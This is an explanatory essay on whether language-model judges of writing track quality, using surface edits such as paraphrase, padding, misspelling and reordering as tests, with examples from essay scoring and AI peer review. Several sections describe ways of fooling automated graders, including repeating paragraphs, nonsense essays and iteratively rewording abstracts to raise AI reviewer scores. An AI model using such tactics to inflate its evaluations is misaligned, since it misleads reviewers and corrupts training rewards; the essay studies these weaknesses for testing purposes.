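# Testing whether language model evaluations of writing track quality or surface edits

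## How language models judge writing, and why surface edits are used to test them

A large language model can evaluate writing by giving it a mark, choosing between texts or writing comments. Researchers call this practice "LLM-as-a-judge". The judge consists of the model, the instructions that go with each text and usually a rubric, which is a written list of criteria and score levels. Such judges now mark student answers, review research papers, advise people on their drafts and supply the scores that developers use to train other models.

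A language model's judgment of a text is useful only if it tracks the text's quality. One way to test this is to edit the text without changing its quality, such as by rewording sentences or altering the layout, and have the model grade it again. If the score changes more than it does when the model regrades the original, something other than quality is affecting it.

### Scores, choices and comments

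A language model judging a pupil's essay that argues a town should close its high street to cars might give it a score, such as "4 out of 6" under a rubric for argument. It might compare the essay with a classmate's and answer "Essay B is better". Or it might write a comment, such as "You claim that shops will gain customers, but you give no evidence from any town that has tried this." Many judges return a score and comments together. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) also lists ranking and multiple-choice selection as common forms, though a ranking is close to a series of comparisons.

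Comparing texts in pairs and scoring them one at a time have different drawbacks. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) points out that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates. Ten essays make 45 pairs, and 100 make 4,950. Scoring each text alone avoids this, but it can miss small differences between two texts, and the scores may shift with a different judge model. According to *RealMath-Eval* (2026), comparisons are central to collecting the preferences that developers use to train models, while single scores matter most where the score itself has to be meaningful, as in rubric-based grading and educational feedback.

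Grading is the oldest of these uses and predates language models. The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE exam for graduate school applicants, has used a program called e-rater since 1999, according to *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2*, by e-rater's developers Attali and Burstein (2006). E-rater computes a small set of features from an essay and combines them into a score. Newer systems use language models. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) describes one that grades short answers on a test of teamwork and similar skills. A language model picks out relevant features of each answer, and a regression formula turns them into a mark from 1 to 5.

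The AAAI-26 artificial intelligence conference gave each of the 22,977 main-track papers in full review one clearly labelled AI review. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report that the system wrote the reviews in under a day for less than a dollar each. The reviews listed strengths and weaknesses but gave no score or recommendation, and they replaced no human reviewer. Senior committee members could still read them when deciding which papers went through to the second round, so written comments can influence a decision without a score.

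Requests for advice on drafts are harder to count, because a model asked to improve a text both judges and rewrites it. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat, found that almost a quarter of all use was for editing text. Deciding what to edit involves some judgment about what is weak, even if the user never sees that judgment.

The use of judges that readers are least likely to see is in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer gets a numerical reward, and training makes highly rewarded kinds of answer more likely. A judge can supply the reward. *Autorubric* (2026) demonstrates this with a small model, Qwen3-4B. A larger model checked each answer against about seven yes-or-no criteria, and the resulting score was the reward. Judging cost about $12 for fifty training steps. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge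 and Reward Modeling* (2026) uses rubric-based judges in the same way for open-ended requests. A fault in the judge matters more in training than in a single grade, because if the judge overrates long answers, training pushes the model towards writing long answers to everyone.

### What agreement with human graders leaves open

The usual evidence for a judge is that its marks match those of human graders. For essays the standard measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (2025) takes as its main index in a synthesis of published studies. Let O(i, j) be the number of essays that a human marked i and the judge marked j, and let E(i, j) be the number expected if both kept their overall spread of marks but had no connection with each other. Then, summing over all pairs of marks:

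kappa = 1 − [Σ (i − j)² · O(i, j)] / [Σ (i − j)² · E(i, j)]

Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Because the gap between the two scores is squared, a three-point miss counts nine times as much as a one-point miss.

Suppose teachers sort 100 essays into 50 strong and 50 weak. Of these, 45 of the strong essays are long and 45 of the weak ones are short. A judge that only counts words, and labels every long essay strong, agrees with the teachers on 90 essays, which gives a kappa of 0.8. It mislabels all five short strong essays and all five long weak ones. A grader who read all 100 carefully and made ten mistakes would get the same kappa. The word counter's kappa also depends on the mix of essays. Once pupils learn that longer essays get higher marks, more weak essays will be long, and agreement will fall.

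Human marks can also be an unreliable standard for testing AI judges. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) examined a set of essays whose human markers barely agreed on which were better. The average correlation between two markers' rankings was 0.054, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Giving the AI judges sample marked essays moved their scores towards the human average but did not improve how they ranked the essays, so a judge can get closer to the human marks just by guessing near the middle.

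Human graders may also favour length and polish, so a model judge could agree with them because it shares the fault. The National Council of Teachers of English (NCTE, 2013) blamed high agreement between human and machine scores on testing programmes that train people to score like computers, for example by telling them not to judge whether an essay's information is accurate. The council was arguing against machine scoring, and it gave little evidence of how much of the agreement such training explains.

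*The Research Foundation for the GRE® revised General Test* (Wendler and Bridgeman, 2014) includes an ETS study in which about 1,700 prospective graduate students wrote GRE essays and submitted coursework, which trained raters marked. E-rater's scores on the exam essays correlated 0.24 with the coursework marks, compared with 0.31 for a single human reader's scores. This is stronger support for e-rater than agreement with human scores on the same essays, because the coursework was separate writing. But the essays' word counts might also correlate with the coursework marks, if students who write long exam essays also tend to write good coursework.

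All of this evidence describes averages across texts as people happened to write them. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) write in *Judge Reliability Harness* that a current judge's agreement on a small validation set gives "limited assurance" about what it will do when the formatting, wording or length changes. Finding out requires changing those features and checking how the judge's evaluations respond.

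### The vocabulary of a surface-edit test

The construct is the quality that a score is meant to measure, such as strength of argument or command of English. A construct-irrelevant factor is a feature of the text that can affect the score but is not part of the construct. Whether a feature is irrelevant therefore depends on the construct. One question in Walsh and Ivan's test is how two friends leading a group project, who clash over a strict schedule, could have planned the work better with the group. The construct is collaboration, so spelling is irrelevant to the score, though it would be relevant in an exam of written English.

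A surface edit changes wording, layout, order or polish and is meant to leave the construct unchanged. A substantive edit makes the text better or worse on the construct. Under a rubric for argument, replacing "shops will get more customers" with "retailers will enjoy increased patronage" in the high-street essay is a surface edit, while deleting the essay's only piece of evidence is a substantive edit.

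A judge is invariant to a kind of edit if its verdict stays the same, within a tolerance fixed beforehand. It is sensitive if its verdict moves in the right direction when the text gets better or worse. A judge needs both properties, because one that gave every essay a 4 would be invariant but useless. Dev and colleagues' software tests for both. Some of its edits reformat or paraphrase a text and should not change the verdict, while others rewrite the text so that it plainly violates the rubric and should flip the verdict.

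A language model can give the same text different scores on two occasions, so some scores will change even when nobody has edited the text. The size of this variation is the judge's noise floor. The flip rate is the share of texts whose score or verdict changes between two gradings. A flip rate measured after an edit means little without the flip rate for the same texts graded twice unedited.

### From trick essays to paired tests

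Ellis Page, who developed automated essay scoring in the 1960s, distinguished the qualities he wanted to measure from the features a computer could count. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) quotes his example: a computer of that era could not judge whether a word was apt, but it could measure the share of uncommon words in an essay, in the hope that the two were correlated. E-rater later used the rarity and average length of words to measure vocabulary. Les Perelman, a writing scholar at MIT and a persistent critic of such programs, compares them to a visitor who sees a wall of books and concludes that the owner is well read. The visitor is usually right, but will be wrong if a decorator bought the books by the foot. Perelman's earlier chapter, *Construct Validity, Length, Score, and Time in Holistically Graded Writing Assessments*, noted that the original case for these programs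 was that they closely replicated human scores, and that this had proved insufficient.

In *Stumping E-Rater* (Powers, Burstein and colleagues, 2002), ETS invited writing experts to fool its essay-scoring program, e-rater. The writers received a description of how e-rater worked, including particular cue words, and for each exam question they tried to write one essay that would score too high and one that would score too low. Two trained readers who did not know what each writer intended then marked the essays by the ordinary GRE criteria. Twenty-seven people produced 63 essays. The writers expected e-rater to overrate 30 of them, and it overrated 26, three of those by three points or more on a six-point scale. Attempts to make it underrate essays succeeded less often, in 10 of 24 cases. The most effective trick was to repeat the same paragraphs several times, or to repeat one paragraph with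 the first sentence reworded, a few key words swapped and the rest reordered.

E-rater's scores had been within one point of human readers' scores on 93% of ordinary GRE essays, but on essays written to trick it, that figure was about 65%. The two human readers were still within a point of each other on 92% of the trick essays. ETS added flags for repeated text, and in 2008 it began using e-rater alongside human readers to score the GRE. By 2014, according to Wendler and Bridgeman, ETS used e-rater only to check the human score. If there was a discrepancy, a second person read the essay, and every final score came from people.

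Perelman wanted to know whether fooling the program took any writing skill. In 2014, he and three undergraduates built the Basic Automatic B.S. Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, which takes one to three keywords and produces pages of grammatical-looking nonsense. One essay that earned e-rater's top mark of 6 contains the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Sixteen of 38 BABEL essays got a 6 on ETS's practice website. The results table in *BABEL Generator*, which Perelman published online, suggests that length affected the marks. The four shortest essays, at roughly 480 to 540 words, were the only ones to get a 4, the lowest mark given, while most of the top-scoring essays had more than 950 words.

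ETS researchers later built a filter that catches BABEL's output. Perelman concedes that no candidate could run the generator in an exam room, but he worries that candidates can memorise long words and pad their paragraphs without it. The worry is fair, but nonsense essays are weak evidence for it because they are so different from what candidates write. ETS ran a more informative experiment in the same year, replacing 5% of the words in essays with longer, rarer ones, and found only a modest rise in scores. Perelman objects that 5% is just ten words in a 200-word essay. Whatever the right percentage, this design compares an essay with an altered copy of itself, so the change in score comes from the edit. That comparison wasn't possible with the trick essays or BABEL's output, which had no unaltered originals.

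Software engineers had long used paired comparisons of this kind, which they call metamorphic testing. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea to language processing with a method called CheckList. An invariance test in CheckList makes a change that should not matter, such as swapping one city's name for another in a tweet about an airline, which should not alter a program's verdict on whether the tweet is positive. A directional expectation test makes a change with a known effect. For example, adding "You are lame." should not make the verdict more positive. Google's commercial sentiment product of the time failed 20.8% of the location tests and 34.6% of the tests that added a negative phrase. Both kinds of test can be used without knowing the correct verdict on the original text, which is an advantage for essays because human markers may not agree on one.

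In 2023, Zheng and colleagues applied this kind of testing to language models acting as judges. In their benchmark, MT-Bench, chatbots answered 80 two-part questions, and GPT-4 and other models judged the answers. GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. The researchers also tested the judges for biases. To measure position bias, a tendency to favour a text because of where it appears in a comparison, they showed each judge two similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in under 24%. The test was hard because some of the pairs were nearly impossible for people to tell apart. To measure verbosity bias, they took 23 answers containing a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded list before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5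 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, and GPT-4 only 8.7%. Repeated paragraphs had exposed a similar weakness in e-rater two decades earlier.

Those models are long out of date and the figures are only of historical interest, but one difficulty the researchers met is still relevant. They suspected self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own text above equally good text by others. GPT-4 chose its own answers more often than human voters chose them, but it also favoured some other models' answers, and the data were limited. A controlled test would have required rewriting one model's answer in another's style, and the researchers saw no easy way to do that without also changing its quality.

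## Deciding which edits should leave a judgment unchanged

To check that a rewrite has kept a text's quality, a tester first needs to decide what counts as equal quality. The simplest answer is a list of edits that should make no difference at all. Let f(x) be the score that a judge gives to a text x, and let T(x) be the same text after an edit T. The judge has exact invariance if

f(T(x)) = f(x)

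for every text x and every edit T on the list.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, illustrates a similar rule with an example in which a user asks for a mark out of 5 for Mike's proof of the Pythagorean theorem, and then for an identical proof by Maria. If Mike gets a 5, Maria should get a 5 too, and giving her a 4.5 counts as a violation. The example comes from the October 2025 version. OpenAI revised the document in August 2026, but the main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other matters, such as teenagers and false premises.

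Requiring exactly equal scores is reasonable here because a name has no bearing on whether a proof is correct, but it is harder to defend for changes of wording. The judge's scores vary from one grading to the next, so f(x) has to be its average score over many gradings, or even an unedited text would fail the test. Rewording also rarely leaves a text exactly as good as it was. "Retailers will enjoy increased patronage" is a little harder to read than "shops will get more customers", and a judge that took off a hundredth of a point for the harder wording would not obviously be making a mistake.

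### Equal merit within a tolerance

A more forgiving definition compares the merit of the two texts. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, study authors who reword a paper's abstract to get a better score from an AI reviewer. Let V(x) be the score that a consensus of responsible human experts would give to a manuscript x. An edited manuscript x' counts as equivalent to x if

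|V(x') − V(x)| ≤ ε

where the tolerance ε allows for the noise in human reviewing. The two versions need not mean the same thing. An abstract that leads with a different finding is equivalent to the original if experts would think the paper equally good. The AI reviewer has a fault, which Li and colleagues call a sensitivity mismatch, if its score rises a lot while V hardly changes.

This definition gives a simple argument for why accurate feedback requires invariance. Suppose that a judge's score is never more than η away from V. Then for two equivalent texts

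|f(x') − f(x)| ≤ |f(x') − V(x')| + |V(x') − V(x)| + |V(x) − f(x)| ≤ 2η + ε.

If an edit can change the score a text deserves by at most ε = 0.2, and the judge's score rises by 1.2 points, at least one of the two scores must be wrong by half a point or more. This holds even if nobody knows what score either text deserves, but without that knowledge the tester cannot tell which version the judge got wrong.

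V and ε are hard to specify. If ε is the typical disagreement between two individual reviewers, it can be so large that the definition excludes almost nothing. In the physics assessment study, human markers' rankings of the same essays barely correlated, so even a serious change to one of those essays might count as equivalent. Averaging over more reviewers helps. If their errors are independent, the average of 25 reviewers has about one-fifth the typical error of a single reviewer, but few testers can afford 25 experts for every edit.

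To protect merit, Li and colleagues edited only the abstract, about 3.5% of a paper's text. This keeps the experiments and results fixed, but the claims can still change. One of their three rewriting strategies exaggerates the paper's contribution. A careful reviewer who noticed the exaggeration would probably think less of the paper, so V should fall and the two versions are no longer equivalent. The edit is still useful as a one-sided test, since an accurate judge should not raise its score for an exaggeration.

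*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classifies edits by the correct verdict rather than by opinion. An edit preserves the construct if the correct verdict under a given criterion stays the same, and changes the construct if that verdict changes. The paper's criterion is whether a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. It treats the answer as a fact about the claim and the evidence, although establishing that fact requires human annotators. This keeps a prejudice shared by every human reviewer from becoming part of the standard. But it is doubtful that any such fact determines whether an essay deserves a 4 or a 5 for style.

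### How the construct sorts the edits

Under both definitions, whether two texts are equivalent depends on what the judge is supposed to measure. Chen and colleagues give the example of a change of register, such as from chatty to formal, which preserves the construct if the criterion is whether claims match their evidence but changes it if the criterion is tone. The size of an edit doesn't indicate whether the verdict should change. Replacing "some towns" with "all towns" alters one word but may change the correct verdict, while rewriting the whole paragraph may not.

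Whether spelling should affect a score depends on what the test measures. Correcting every misspelled word should not change the score in Walsh and Ivan's test of teamwork and similar skills, but it should raise the score in a test of written English. The same applies to grammar and organisation, which Walsh and Ivan also treated as irrelevant to the skills they were testing.

Other edits can have opposite effects under two criteria. Ludwick and Hsiao (2026), in *SANE*, point out that adding a relevant detail to a summary should lower its score for concision but may raise its score for coverage. This is a problem for software that applies one fixed list of edits to every judge. For example, the tool by Dev and colleagues lists changes of length as edits that should not affect a score, which would be wrong for a judge of concision.

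Ludwick and Hsiao checked how often such mismatches happen. They paired that tool's seven kinds of edit with five judges, which scored summaries for faithfulness to the source, fluency, coherence, professionalism and toxicity. A panel of three GPT-5.2 runs then voted on whether each edit and its expected effect suited the judge, and accepted 25 of the 35 pairings. Ludwick and Hsiao's own system, in which a model devises edits for each judge separately, did somewhat better, with 108 of 133 accepted. So tailoring the edits helps, but the panel, itself made up of language models, still found nearly a fifth of the tailored ones unsuitable.

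People can disagree about what counts as a surface edit even when they are given the same criterion. Chen and colleagues had three annotators compare 478 pairs of sentences and decide whether the second claimed more than the evidence allowed. For edits meant to preserve the claim, average agreement between annotators was 100% on changes of format, 98% on register and 97% on reordering. It was only 69% on padding and 40% on elaboration, so the researchers dropped those two kinds of edit, having set a minimum of 75% in advance. Some of the padding had included phrases like "as is well known", which look like filler but add a claim. Annotators still disagreed after such phrases were filtered out. In a new batch of 46 pairs, one annotator thought that describing a thing more precisely had changed the claim in 32 cases, while the other two almost never did. Anyone who tests a judge by lengthening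 a text will probably face the same disagreement.

Once a tester has decided what the score should measure, edits fall into three classes. Some must not change the score by more than the judge's normal random variation. Some may change it, but only within a limit set in advance. The rest must change it in the right direction. The table applies these classes to edits of the essay about closing a high street to cars.

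| Edit to the essay | Effect on a score for argument | Effect on a score for command of English |
|---|---|---|
| Add blank lines between paragraphs | None | None |
| Correct every spelling mistake | None | Must rise |
| Untangle a sentence so that its reasoning is easier to follow | May rise, within a bound | Must rise |
| Delete the only piece of evidence | Must fall | None |

*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) sorts the parts of a research paper by how much an editor may change them. In the free zone, which covers the abstract, introduction, related work, discussion and conclusion, an editor may rewrite anything but may not add claims that the original paper does not support. In the limited zone, which covers descriptions of methods and analyses of results, the editor may change the wording and order but not the facts. The editor may not change data, tables, figures,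 equations, proofs or numerical results.

These zones are easy to apply and guarantee that the evidence stays the same, but edits in the free zone can still change a paper's merit. Authors use the related-work section to explain what is new about their paper, so adding an accurate comparison with earlier research could properly raise a reviewer's opinion of the contribution. Yang and colleagues partly allow for this by accepting that reviewers may give credit for clearer writing. They object to scores for scientific value that rise systematically because of presentation. Many edits in the free zone therefore belong in the middle class, where the test result depends on the size of the bound.

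### Whether clarity is part of quality

The middle class of edits exists because of an objection to surface-edit tests. Writing is supposed to communicate, so a clearer essay is a better essay, and a judge that scores a polished version higher may be right.

Human experts reward clearer writing. In *Writing Matters*, Feld, Lines and Ross (2023) had two professional editors make 30 papers by economics PhD students easier to read, which took about six hours per paper. The students checked that the edited versions kept their meaning. Thirty economists, who didn't know about the editing, then each rated five papers in original form and five others in edited form. They rated the edited versions 0.4 points higher on an 11-point scale (0.2 standard deviations) and were 8.4 percentage points more likely to accept them for a conference. If V is the score experts give, careful language editing changes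 V.

This could mean that clarity is part of a paper's academic quality, or that economists are as easily swayed by polish as anyone else. The experiment cannot distinguish between the two. The economists spent a median of four and a half minutes on each paper, and in that time a clear introduction may be the only way to find out what a paper contributes. A referee with a whole afternoon might find the same contribution in the unedited version. For a definition based on merit, it makes sense to define V as the judgment of a reader who has enough time and applies the rubric, because otherwise the standard will include the shortcuts of hurried readers.

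Some of the 0.4 points may also come from changes in substance. The editors had guidelines to remove hedges such as "fairly" and "I would argue" unless they were needed to avoid misunderstanding. Chen and colleagues class removing a hedge as an edit that can make a claim stronger than its evidence. The students approved the changes, but they may not have minded sounding more certain.

Even with these doubts, the objection is strong enough to rule out requiring that overall quality scores stay exactly the same, but it does not justify arbitrarily large increases. The economists' 0.2 standard deviations is a reasonable starting point for an upper bound. That gain came from hours of professional work, so light rewording should earn less. The bound should also depend on the original, because Feld and colleagues found that editing made a particularly large difference to poorly written papers.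 A big increase for an already clear text would be hard to defend.

A rubric that scores clarity separately makes the test stricter, because a clearer version may score higher on clarity but should keep the same scores for evidence and reasoning. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) takes this approach to measures of peer review quality. It excludes the measures of presentation, readability and technical vocabulary, and requires only the remaining 29, such as depth and constructiveness, to stay stable when a model rewords the review. It also separates detectable shifts from shifts large enough to matter. A relevance measure rose by 0.012 on a five-point scale, which was detectable across 4,044 rewrites but within the paper's tolerance, while a comprehensiveness measure rose by 0.383, which exceeded the tolerance.

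Separate scores can also show whether a judge is rewarding clarity. When Li and colleagues' rewritten abstracts raised the overall rating, the scores for soundness and contribution rose more than the score for presentation. If the AI reviewers had been rewarding better writing, the presentation score should have risen most.

Giving generous credit for clarity can disadvantage researchers who write in a second language and can't pay for editing. Only four of the 22 students in Feld and colleagues' study were native English speakers, and most researchers have to pay for the kind of editing these students got free. Whether this disadvantage is unfair depends again on what the evaluation is meant to measure. A journal may reasonably want readable papers, but a judge assessing whether the statistics support the conclusion has no reason to prefer authors who can afford an editor.

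### How small shifts add up

A bound on each edit is not a bound on a series of edits. Let x₀ be the original text and x₁, x₂ and so on be successive versions, and suppose that each edit may move the score by up to 0.1. After n edits the most that can be guaranteed is

|f(xₙ) − f(x₀)| ≤ 0.1 × n.

Twenty edits, each of them acceptable, could move an essay by 2 points, from a 4 to a 6 on a six-point scale.

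If the shifts were random, many would cancel out. Twenty independent shifts of 0.1, each as likely to be up as down, typically leave the score about 0.45 points from where it started. But a writer who shows each version to the judge and keeps only the changes that raise the score will get much closer to the full 2 points. Li and colleagues' method selects changes this way over five rounds. In each round, it produces several rewordings of an abstract, has an AI reviewer score them, and starts the next round from the highest-scoring one.

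The text's quality can drift in the same way as the score. Consider five versions of a sentence in the high-street essay:

- Shops will gain many customers.
- Shops will gain customers.
- Shops should gain customers.
- Shops may gain customers.
- Shops may keep their customers.

The last version makes a different and much weaker claim than the first, even though a reader comparing neighbouring versions might accept every step as a slight change of wording. Differences small enough to tolerate individually can add up, so a tester who approves each edit against the previous version can end up with a text that is not equivalent to the original.

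Medical researchers know this problem from non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is at most slightly worse than the current one. Everson-Stewart and Emerson's *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials* describes how a series of treatments, each slightly worse than the last, can end with doctors accepting one that is useless or harmful. The choice of comparison treatment is one factor that may affect how fast this bio-creep happens.

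The remedy for edited texts is to compare every version with the original. Yang and colleagues do this for the judge's comments. They start each round of edits to a paper from the best version so far, but always compare the new reviews with reviews of the original paper. Someone should also read the final version of the text beside the first and decide whether the two are still equally good.

### What should stay the same in comments

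Comments need a different rule from scores, because a good comment refers to the specific text being judged. Suppose the judge comments that the pupil gives no evidence for the claim that shops will gain customers. If the pupil rewords the claim without adding evidence, the judge should still point out the missing evidence, though it may now quote the new wording. If the judge also said the second sentence was too long, and the pupil has split it in two, that criticism should disappear. If the edit moves the third paragraph to the start, a comment on that paragraph should now refer to it as the first.

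One way to write this down is to let W(x) be the set of substantive weaknesses that the judge names in a text x, leaving out remarks on particular sentences. The condition for a surface edit T is then

W(T(x)) = W(x).

Comparing a judge's comments word for word before and after an edit would be a bad test. If a pupil has fixed a long sentence, the judge should stop criticizing it, so an identical list of comments would be wrong. A comment can also disappear by chance, because a judge may mention only some of an essay's weaknesses each time. If the judge doesn't mention missing evidence after a rewording, that counts against it only if it mentioned the problem more often in repeated comments on the original.

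A comment's severity matters as well as its presence. "You might consider adding an example" and "the argument fails without evidence" point to the same gap, but only the second shows how serious it is. To measure this, Yang and colleagues have a separate model compare reviews of the original and revised papers. The model rates the changes in perceived strengths and in the severity of weaknesses, each from −10 to +10. Comparing scores alone could miss such changes, since a reviewer could give both versions the same score but describe the flaws much more gently the second time.

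Some evidence suggests that judgments about specific contents are steadier than overall impressions. In *Judging a Review by its Cover*, only seven of the 29 measures stayed within the tolerance when a model reworded the reviews. These included counts of insights and measures of whether a review contained criticism or discussed the paper's methods, but none of the broad ratings, such as fairness or overall quality. Some measures of specific contents also failed, namely those of praise, examples and suggestions, although they shifted by no more than about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The study concerned judgments of reviews, so we can only guess whether the same holds for comments on essays.

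### Why an invariant judge can still be a bad one

A judge that never changes its verdict passes any invariance test. Chen and colleagues compare it to a thermometer welded to a fixed reading. They describe a judge by two probabilities. S is the probability that its verdict stays the same after an edit that preserves the construct, and R is the probability that its verdict changes after an edit that changes the construct. The constant judge has S = 1 and R = 0, while a judge that changes its verdict after every edit has S = 0 and R = 1.

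Chen and colleagues prove that every combination of S and R is possible, so a high S is not evidence of a high R. Averaging the two doesn't solve this, because a judge that never changes its verdict and a judge that always changes it both get 0.5. The seven judges they tested averaged 0.945 for S and 0.319 for R. For scores on a scale, R is also too lenient because it counts any change, so a judge would get credit for raising an essay's mark after the pupil deleted the evidence.

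This objection shows that invariance is not enough for honest feedback. The earlier argument that invariance is necessary still holds, because the constant judge, which gives a strong essay and a weak one the same mark, is also inaccurate. A test should therefore include some edits that must change the score.

A judge with perfect S and R can still mislead people. For example, a judge might always score a text one point higher than it deserves. Surface edits would not change its scores, and real improvements or deteriorations would change them by the right amount, but every score would still be too high. Invariance and sensitivity concern differences between versions of a text, so they cannot reveal an error that is the same in every version.

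OpenAI's standards for honest feedback cover this kind of error. The company wants its models to respond to people's work like a firm sounding board and not "a sponge that doles out praise". In one example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku that doesn't follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. A warm reply that never mentions the syllables would violate the standard, even if the model gave the same reply to every rewording of the poem.

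Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the values the company wants its model Claude to have, says Claude should assert only what it believes, express as much confidence as the evidence supports, and volunteer information that the user would want. It rules out empty validation, deliberately vague answers and false impressions created by selective emphasis. A judge could break each of these rules and still give the same feedback before and after every edit. It could tell every pupil that the essay is "a promising draft with room to develop", or list four small problems and leave out the one that makes the argument fail. To catch that, a tester has to compare the feedback with what a careful reader finds in the essay.

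## Writing surface edits and checking that quality stayed the same

Some kinds of surface edit are much more likely than others to change a text's quality by accident. The examples below use this paragraph from a pupil's essay, with a rubric that scores only strength of argument:

> The town should close its high street to cars. The council tried this on six weekends last summer, and most of the shops took more money than usual. The air would also be cleaner, because cars cause most of the pollution on the street. Some people would have to park further away, but the station car park is only five minutes' walk from the shops.

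### Edits in rising order of risk

The safest edits change only white space. Dev and colleagues use three kinds: adding or removing blank lines between paragraphs, inserting clusters of spaces within lines, and indenting the starts of lines. A short program can make these edits and verify them by deleting all white space from both versions and checking that the remaining characters match. If the score changes by more than the judge's normal variation, the wording cannot be the cause. These edits are risky only where layout affects meaning, as in a poem or a nested list.

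Adding spelling errors to a text tests whether a judge that is meant to score ideas is also marking spelling. Walsh and Ivan used a program that altered each character with a fixed probability, from 5% to 50%. Of the alterations, 40% replaced a character with a random letter, 30% deleted one and 30% inserted one. When the probability was 30%, "robust to spelling errors" became "rnobstOo speloiVg errgprs". Random errors are a harsher test than most essays would be, because real pupils make mistakes like "becuase", which readers barely notice. Random errors can also change the meaning, since one wrong letter turns "not" into "now". A tester can avoid this by using a list of common misspellings and leaving out any that are real words.

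Swapping synonyms while keeping the sentence structure fixed tests whether a judge favours particular words, such as rare or formal ones. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) used the nlpaug software library to make synonym swaps, typos, inserted words and paraphrases in students' short science answers. An open-weight model, Qwen 2.5, then graded the edited answers. Synonym swaps reduced its accuracy more than any other edit. The researchers examined two answers counted as wrongly marked down and found that a swap could change the meaning or break the grammar, so the judge may have been right about the edited text. Few words have exact synonyms, and in the pupil's paragraph even replacing "most of the shops" with "many of the shops" weakens the evidence.

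A paraphrase changes both the words and the sentence structure. A language model usually writes it, with instructions to keep every point. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, a study of how far peer reviewers repeat one another, Gusev (2026) also had a model rewrite reviews from an outline of their points, which should leave less of the original phrasing. The typical mistake in a paraphrase is to fix a flaw in the original. Suppose the pupil had written "The council closed it for six weekends", which leaves open whether the council kept out cars or shut the street to everyone. A paraphraser would probably pick the sensible reading and write "closed it to traffic". That is what the pupil meant, but it makes the argument clearer, so the pupil would get credit for the paraphraser's work.

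Changing the reading level tests whether a judge rewards complicated writing. Walsh and Ivan had GPT-5 mini rephrase answers for a higher or lower school grade and keep their meaning. They measured the result with the Flesch–Kincaid formula:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Splitting every 20-word sentence into two of 10 words lowers the reading grade level by 3.9, even if the vocabulary stays the same. One answer in the test dropped from grade 11.7 to grade 2.5 after edits such as changing "acknowledging that openly" to "Saying this out loud", and both versions scored 4.6 out of 5. But the edits also shortened the answers, from an average of 54 words in the originals to 42 in the simplest versions. Some of the missing words may have carried useful detail, so a lower score for the simplest versions would not prove that the judge dislikes simple writing.

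Changing a text's length tests whether a judge gives credit for extra words. Walsh and Ivan padded answers in four ways: with a second copy of the answer, a sentence naming the skill being tested, a summary of the scenario, or a stock sentence promising a respectful and non-judgmental approach. The first three add no content, though a repeated answer is more tedious to read. The stock sentence does, because respect is relevant to a test of teamwork, so a judge could reasonably give it some credit. Dev and colleagues' longer versions also contain "additional explanation", which may well strengthen an argument. Shortening a text can remove content, as cutting the last thirteen words of the pupil's paragraph would remove the answer to the parking objection.

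Reordering tests whether a judge gives too much weight to whatever comes first. It keeps nearly all the words, but it works only for points that do not depend on each other. The pupil's points about shops and air are independent, but the remark about the station car park makes no sense before the objection it answers. Even independent points contain words that depend on the sentences around them. If the sentence about air moves ahead of the one about the council's trial, "also" no longer has an earlier point to add to, and "tried this" seems to refer to pollution.

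Full polishing by a language model can combine all these changes. It is the most realistic edit, because many writers do it, but it is the least useful for isolating the effect of any one change. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 pre-ChatGPT student essays about self-driving cars. Even when told to correct only the grammar, the models often changed the argument. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for the cars because the perks did not outweigh the cons. Claude Haiku's grammar edit changed the reason to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, which contradicted the conclusion. The models were also given an expert's advice on improving each essay, which may explain some changes of content but surely does not explain this reversal.

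Rewriting a research paper can also change its claims. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had models rewrite whole papers in response to AI reviews. Most of the changes were stylistic, but some rewrites added interpretations that the experiments did not support.

### One paragraph in four versions

Here is the pupil's paragraph with five common misspellings:

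> The town shoud close its high street to cars. The council tryed this on six weekends last summer, and most of the shops took more mony than usual. The air would also be cleaner, becuase cars cause most of the polution on the street. Some people would have to park further away, but the station car park is only five minutes' walk from the shops.

A paraphrase:

> The town should ban cars from its high street. The council did so on six weekends last summer, and most shops took more money than usual. Cars produce most of the street's pollution, so a ban would also make the air cleaner. Some people would have to park further away, but the station car park is only a five-minute walk from the shops.

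A reordering, with the connecting words repaired:

> The town should close its high street to cars. The air would be cleaner, because cars cause most of the pollution on the street. When the council tried a closure on six weekends last summer, most of the shops also took more money than usual. Some people would have to park further away, but the station car park is only five minutes' walk from the shops.

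And a full polish:

> Closing the high street to cars would benefit the whole town. A trial on six weekends last summer showed that the policy increases shops' takings. It would also make the air cleaner, since cars cause most of the pollution on the street. Although some people would have to park further away, the station car park is only five minutes' walk from the shops.

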